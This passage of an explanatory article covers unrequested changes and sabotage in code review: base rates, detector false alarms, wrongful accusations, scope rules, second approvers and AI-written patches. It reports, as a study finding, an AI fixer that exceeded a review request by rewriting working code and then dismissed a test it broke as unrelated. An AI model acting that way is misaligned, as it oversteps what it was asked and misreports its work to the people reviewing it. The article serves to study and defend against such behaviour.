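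Their data also show that nearly all items with a weak sign of attack can be harmless. After they had filtered out known machine-generated markers, 3.4% of the items still contained hidden text, mostly notes to human editors, disabled text and traces left by tools. Every attack they counted had hidden text because they looked for attacks only there, so the likelihood ratio is about 29. That is several times the ceiling for unrequested refactoring, yet only about one in 114,000 items with hidden text was an attack.

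Malicious software packages are far more common. *MalGuard* (2025) examined all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks and confirmed 113 as malicious, about one in 570. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found about one in 1,000 among 91,949 packages. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 among 8,249 new packages, or one in 38. These studies used different detection tools, covered different periods, and may have counted packages differently. All three figures are minimums because they include only what the tools found.

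The package rates probably overstate the risk from a pull request to an established project. Someone who uploads a malicious package usually wrote all of it to attack whoever installs it, and doesn't have to get a change past a maintainer. The hidden-text rate may understate the risk from a pull request, since most comments and issues contain no code to sabotage. If one change in 1,000 is sabotaged, about 31% of Lily's flags would be right. If one in 3.3 million is sabotaged, about one flag in 7,300 would be right.

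*MalTotal* (2026) shows that a tool's flags are more often correct when malicious code is more common. It scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories and flagged 1,553 as possibly malicious, of which 502 turned out to be harmless. The false alarm rate was about 0.4%, twice Lily's, yet two thirds of the flags were correct because nearly 1% of the repositories were malicious. With 100 malicious cases in a million, the same false alarm rate would produce about 4,000 false flags, and at most 2.4% of all flags would be correct.

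### Adding up several signs

A reviewer who notices several suspicious signs can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent both among honest changes and among sabotaged ones. This means that within each group, one sign is no more common when another is present.

Suppose that 30% of honest pull requests contain an unrequested edit, 30% have a vague description, and all sabotaged ones have both. Each sign is then 3.3 times as common in sabotage as in honest work. Multiplying the two ratios gives 11, which is correct if the signs are independent among honest pull requests, because only 9% of those would have both. But an honest author who tidies up in passing may well describe it only as "also some clean-up". If the same 30% of honest pull requests had both signs, the combined ratio would still be 3.3, and the vague description would add no evidence of sabotage.

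The same problem arises with authors. Nearly every beginner has a new account, no earlier contributions and no followers, so these are not three independent warnings.

Agreement between two tools is better evidence if they make different mistakes. If Lily and PRGuard both flagged a change and their errors were independent, the chance of sabotage in the example would rise to about 23%. But most of Lily's false alarms on commits came from huge merges, which might well trigger false alarms from PRGuard too.

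### When a weak sign justifies a closer look

A chance of one in 2,100 is no reason to accuse anyone, but it can be a good reason to spend another ten minutes on a change. Extra checking is worthwhile if the chance of finding sabotage, multiplied by the harm this would prevent, exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. At ten minutes per change, reviewers would spend 350 hours on average to find one saboteur, even if the check never missed. That would be worthwhile for a program that handles logins on millions of computers, but not for a hobby project that draws fractals.

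A better sign of sabotage greatly reduces the time needed to find a saboteur. In the example, spending ten minutes on each of Lily's flags would take about four hours per saboteur found. Doing the same for flags from PRGuard with GPT-5.5 would take about 245 hours, although those checks would also find accidental vulnerabilities.

The workload also depends on how many changes a team handles. A project that receives 20 pull requests a week can tolerate a 10% false alarm rate, which means two false alarms a week. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub's figure of nearly 130 million merged pull requests a month, which at the same rate would produce nearly 13 million false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* adjusted its tool's false alarm rate to the volume. It set the rate at 0.1% for all of PyPI, which produced about two false alarms a day, and allowed 10% for a company that used 1,596 packages, which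 produced 1.24 a day.

When false alarms pile up, people stop acting on them. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), interviewees close to PyPI's maintainers said that false alarms left its malware checks with little or no value. At the time, administrators removed about 20 malicious packages for every 20,000 releases.

Maintainers may also weaken a check because it raises too many alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examined edits to Sigma, a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in computer logs, and counted 1,642 that suppressed alarms. Commit messages contained words such as "false positive" or "noisy" for 30.9% of the suppressions the study could match to a single commit, compared with 3.0% of other revisions. These suppressions build up and persist, and each one could later let a real attack pass unnoticed.

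### What false accusations cost

A false alarm takes up a few minutes if the reviewer only rereads the code, but it does much more harm if someone acts on it as proof. A project that banned the author of every change Lily flagged in the example would expel 22 honest contributors for each saboteur. Reading the few lines she points to would usually prevent this.

In May 2025 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that Kees Cook, a long-standing kernel developer who had spoken for the advisory board during the Minnesota affair, seemed to have "actively maliciously modified" the code. According to *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions* (Corbet, 2025), Cook had asked Torvalds to merge four commits. Torvalds found that Cook's copy of the code also contained rewritten versions of many existing commits, including some that falsely named Torvalds as their committer. He had Cook's account on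 the kernel's servers disabled, so Cook could no longer repair the copy. Speculation about an attack spread quickly online.

Cook retraced his steps and reproduced the problem. He had used a common tool to add reviewers' names to a commit, missed a notice that it was about to change 39 commits, and uploaded the result. The tool's maintainer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, said he was "100% convinced" there was no malice and restored Cook's account. Torvalds merged a corrected version on 1 June, the day after the accusation.

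Torvalds had written on the kernel's mailing list that he didn't see how the rewriting could have happened by mistake, so it "almost has to be intentional". In terms of Bayes' rule, he had put the honest share close to zero, which makes the likelihood ratio very large. But the honest share includes accidents that the reviewer hasn't thought of, and Torvalds hadn't thought of this one, even though he created Git, the program that records the commits. He was right to refuse the merge, and suspending the account for a day was defensible given how much depends on the kernel, but the accusation of malice protected nobody.

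Cook had a long record and colleagues who quickly investigated. A newcomer facing the same accusation might leave, and few people would learn that it was false.

Suspicion can also fall on harmless code. On 23 July 2025 the package registry npm removed Stylus, a widely used tool for styling web pages, after a security advisory labelled it malware. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* reports that an account linked to Stylus had published a different package that was malicious, and the resulting ban covered everything associated with the account. Stylus had never contained malicious code. Projects that depended on it could not be built for about 12 hours, and Checkmarx notes that attackers could have used that time to offer harmful "workarounds".

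The Minnesota affair shows how much work suspecting a whole group can create. By Kroah-Hartman's count, 95 developers took part in the re-review and found 349 of the 435 commits correct. Another 25 had flaws that later commits had already fixed, and 39 needed new fixes. Kroah-Hartman also observes that the most prolific developers write the most bugs over time, so a project that judged people by how many bugs they wrote would suspect the contributors it relies on most.

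## Rules for unrequested changes that do not depend on intent

A project can avoid accusations like these by deciding in advance what happens to an unrequested change, whoever wrote it. A reviewer can then reply "please move the permission check to its own pull request" to an old colleague or a stranger without accusing either of them. SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software from tampering between author and user, includes "Trust code, not individuals" among its guiding principles. People make mistakes, lose control of their accounts and occasionally act maliciously, but anyone can analyse their code.

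### One logical change per patch

The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* tells contributors to put each logical change in a separate patch. A bug fix and a speed improvement to the same driver go in two patches, while a single change to many files stays in one. Each patch should be easy to understand and "justifiable on its own merits". Contributors may not edit code in the same patch that moves it to another file, because the edits would be hard to see.

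According to Google's guide, 100 lines is a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but is usually too large if spread across 50. Reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. Most refactoring belongs in a separate change, but a small clean-up, such as renaming a local variable, can stay with a bug fix.

The kernel's rule would require splitting the invoice fix into four patches, while Google's would allow the rename to stay with the date format change. Under either rule, the author would have to submit the deletion of the permission check separately, with a title like "Remove permission check from invoice export", and explain why the program doesn't need the check. An author who had deleted the line by accident would probably notice while splitting the diff.

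Splitting changes takes work, according to both guides. The kernel has to build and run after each patch in a series, because developers tracing a bug may test a version from the middle. Authors can also split changes too finely. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* describes a developer who sent edits to a single file as 500 separate patches.

The rule doesn't expose harm inside a single logical change. The Minnesota patches would have met it, since each was a small fix for a single bug. The rule also does little about changes that are harmful only in combination. The patches that made xz faster had one clear purpose, and the backdoor later depended on them.

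### Keeping clean-up apart from changes in behaviour

In *Structure & Behavior PRs*, the programmer Kent Beck suggests that each pull request should change either the code's structure or its behaviour, never both, and be labelled so reviewers know which to expect. Beck predicts that pull requests will be smaller and that structural ones will be approved quickly, but he offers no data and invites readers to try it for a week.

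The experiment by di Biase and colleagues gives this idea limited support, since separating the refactoring reduced false alarms but did not help reviewers find more bugs.

Quick approval is also risky, because the label is another claim by the author. If someone filed the deleted permission check under "structure", a reviewer who trusted the label might barely look at it. Reviewers need to confirm that a structural change does not change behaviour. Running the same tests before and after the change helps, if they cover the affected behaviour.

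### AI-written patches

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* applies the standard process to AI-assisted contributions. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code, and that person must review everything the AI wrote. The document came with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

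A companion guide, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers all tool-generated work, including the output of older code-rewriting scripts. Dave Hansen wrote in *Documentation*, a draft of the guide, that it contained "fundamentally no new or unique rules". But the guide allows maintainers to reject tool-generated work, review it later than human work, or examine it more closely when a tool generated more of it.

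So the treatment isn't fully equal, although the guide justifies the difference by reviewers' scarce time and doesn't suggest bad motives. This extra scrutiny depends on contributors disclosing their tools, so those who hide them may get an easier review. A scope rule doesn't have this problem, because a reviewer can compare the diff with the request without knowing who or what wrote the code.

### A second approver

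Projects can also require extra approval for changes to sensitive files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that blocks a merge until members of a chosen team approve changes to particular files or folders. Projects could already list the owners of each part of the code in a CODEOWNERS file. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) explains that the new rule focuses on enforcement, and shows an example that requires two approvals for changes to the files that control automated builds.

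The rule makes it obvious when a change affects something sensitive, but it applies to whole files rather than individual lines. If the project listed its login code but not the file that exports invoices, nobody else would have to approve the deletion of the permission check in that file. Listing every file that contains such a check would solve this, but the security team would then have to review many harmless changes.

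Version 1.2 of the SLSA standard, released in November 2025, added requirements for source code (SLSA, 2025). At the highest level, two trusted people, one of whom can be the author, must agree to every change to a protected branch. They must agree to the final version, so nobody can add an unreviewed edit after the approval. SLSA gives the example of a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap who had access to the code and added a commit that redirected funds to themselves, which a second reviewer could have caught.

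In Braz and colleagues' 2021 experiment, 21% of unwarned reviewers found the unchecked number and 65% found the SQL injection. If two such reviewers missed flaws independently, the chance that at least one of them found the flaw would rise to 38% for the unchecked number and 88% for the SQL injection. The real gain from a second reviewer is probably smaller, because reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult flaws and may rely on each other.

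A second approval also takes time that small projects may not have. In xz, the two trusted people would have been Lasse Collin and Jia Tan, so the rule would have required Collin to check all of Jia Tan's commits when he already lacked the time to run the project alone.

SLSA states that its rules do not address two trusted people colluding, a harmful change that looks harmless, or a reviewer who approves without reading. Projects can require more approvals or more senior reviewers, but according to SLSA, these measures have diminishing returns.

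Projects that use AI agents also have to decide whose approval counts. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a user asks Copilot for a pull request, that user's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it. This addresses the common situation in which one person both directs the agent and checks its work. But according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), projects can now let Copilot's own approval count, though the option is off by default. If a project turns it on and requires only one approval, a person's pull request could be merged without any other human reading it.

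Such a merge would not meet SLSA's two-person requirement, because the standard defines a trusted person as a human. SLSA lets organisations exempt trusted robots, such as the update tool Dependabot, from two-person review, but elsewhere it recommends that two people review robots' changes too, since an attacker might take over the robot. The stricter advice seems wiser for coding agents, which do far more varied work than Dependabot.

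### Matching the program to the reviewed source

Reviewers read source code, but most users run a program built from it. An unrequested change can enter during the build, where no reviewer would see it. In the SolarWinds attack, as SLSA describes it, an intruder compromised the company's build system and inserted malicious behaviour into each build.

A reproducible build can expose this kind of tampering. The project publishes the source code, the exact versions of its build tools and the settings it used. Anyone can then repeat the build on a separate computer and should get a bit-for-bit identical file. If the files differ, something besides the published source has affected at least one of them.

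Builds often differ for ordinary reasons, such as a tool writing a date or folder name into the file. Developers have to eliminate all these differences before they can learn much from a mismatch, and someone independent has to do the second build.

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, written for an older version of the standard, describes a build system that signs a record, called provenance, of the source and steps it used. Before accepting a package, the user's software checks that the record names the official source. This check doesn't require a second build and is easier to automate, but users have to trust the build system.

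Neither check detects sabotage in the reviewed source, because a second build would reproduce it. Both would have covered only part of the xz attack, because some of the malicious code was only in the release packages and the rest was in the public repository. Both can also miss a compromised library or build tool unless someone checks it separately.

### Removing unnecessary refactorings automatically

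RefUntangle, a tool by Tian and colleagues, applies a scope rule to agents' patches. It first uses RefactoringMiner to list the refactorings in a patch, then gives a language model the issue, the patch and the list. The model classifies each refactoring by whether it is necessary for the fix and whether it is safe. An unsafe refactoring might change a function's inputs without updating the code that calls it.

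RefUntangle has a model rewrite the patch to keep refactorings that are necessary and safe, repair those that are necessary but unsafe, and remove unnecessary ones even if they are safe.

In one case, an agent correctly fixed a bug in Gson, a Java library for converting data, but also overwrote the top of a file with an unrelated test. RefUntangle removed the stray test and kept the fix. The patch then compiled and passed every test.

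Tian and colleagues tested RefUntangle with two models, on patches that each model had marked for changes and that had not resolved their issue.

| Model | Patches | Compiled before | Compiled after | Newly resolved the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 476 | 94 (19.75%) | 141 (29.62%) | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 70 (18.92%) | 174 (47.03%) | 16 |

Averaged over the two models, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%. With each model, six patches that had compiled no longer did. The test left out patches that had already resolved their issue, so it doesn't measure how often RefUntangle would damage a working fix. Tian and colleagues also did not compare RefUntangle with simply asking the same model to repair the patch, and that request alone might account for some of the improvement.

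RefUntangle's rule applies regardless of why the agent restructured the code. But it covers only refactorings, so in the invoice fix it would undo only the harmless rename.

### When an agent fixes more than the review asked for

A patch that an AI model has rewritten also needs review, because the model may introduce new unrequested changes. The AI company Imbue studied this problem in *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026). On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, one agent wrote a bug fix, another reviewed it, and a third addressed the review comments. The average score did not change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score stayed the same.

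Some fixes got worse, however. In one, Claude Opus had correctly repaired how the web browser qutebrowser read colour values, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model serving as the fixer, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

Imbue also measured how the length of review comments affected the fixer, in 64 trials on 16 tasks. The full comments had more than 6,000 characters, and the summaries had fewer than 1,000.

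| Fixer | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

In one task, Sonnet changed four lines after reading the summary, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. After reading the full comments on the same code, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the code passed only eight tests.

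The original instruction was to fix the issues the reviewer had identified. Imbue tried softer versions, such as telling the fixer to address an issue only when confident its fix was correct. The exact wording mattered little, as long as the fixer was allowed to skip hard issues. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its catastrophic failures, while Opus behaved much the same as before.

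Serious failures were rare to begin with. When Imbue ran the process on 15 fixes that already passed every test, only one got worse, so the evidence that softer instructions help probably comes from few cases. But softening the instructions takes little effort, and it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that agents stayed within limits once the request stated them. An agent told to fix everything may treat leaving a problem alone as unacceptable. It could also stop and ask, although studies of overeager agents have produced conflicting results on whether frameworks that ask first do better.

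Imbue recommends that people handle whatever the fixer skips. If nobody does, those faults stay in the code.

### What strict limits leave unfixed

The same objection applies to scope rules in general. A programmer who has just worked out how a messy function works is well placed to tidy it, but may never return to it if the rules make tidying a separate job. Even Public Object's *Code Changes Should Be Small or Mechanical* (2023), an engineer's argument for small changes, calls refactorings "good and often necessary".

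Tian and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Both models classified roughly half of the agents' refactorings as necessary, so a ban on all refactoring would have blocked a lot of useful work. After controlling for other factors, patches with refactorings that removed something, such as an input to a function, had 2.5 times the odds of compiling and about 4.6 times the odds of resolving the issue. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some refactoring helps.

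The usual reply is that authors can propose the extra work separately. Google suggests starting with a refactoring if that would make the main change simpler, and the Linux kernel's rules let a patch depend on an earlier one. Mixing changes can also leave faults unfixed. The kernel documentation warns that if one patch fixes a critical security bug, rearranges some structures and reformats the code, reviewers may well pass over the patch and the fix will be lost. This warning is advice from experienced developers rather than a measured result.

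This reply assumes that someone will do the postponed work and that someone else will review it. No published study seems to have measured how often that happens. A coding agent can open another pull request in minutes, but a busy maintainer may not review it for months.

Google's exception for small clean-ups is a sensible compromise, as long as the author mentions them. Sending a rename back for its own review would probably take more effort than it was worth. But removing the permission check can wait for a separate review, because if the check really is a duplicate, leaving it in place for another week does no harm.
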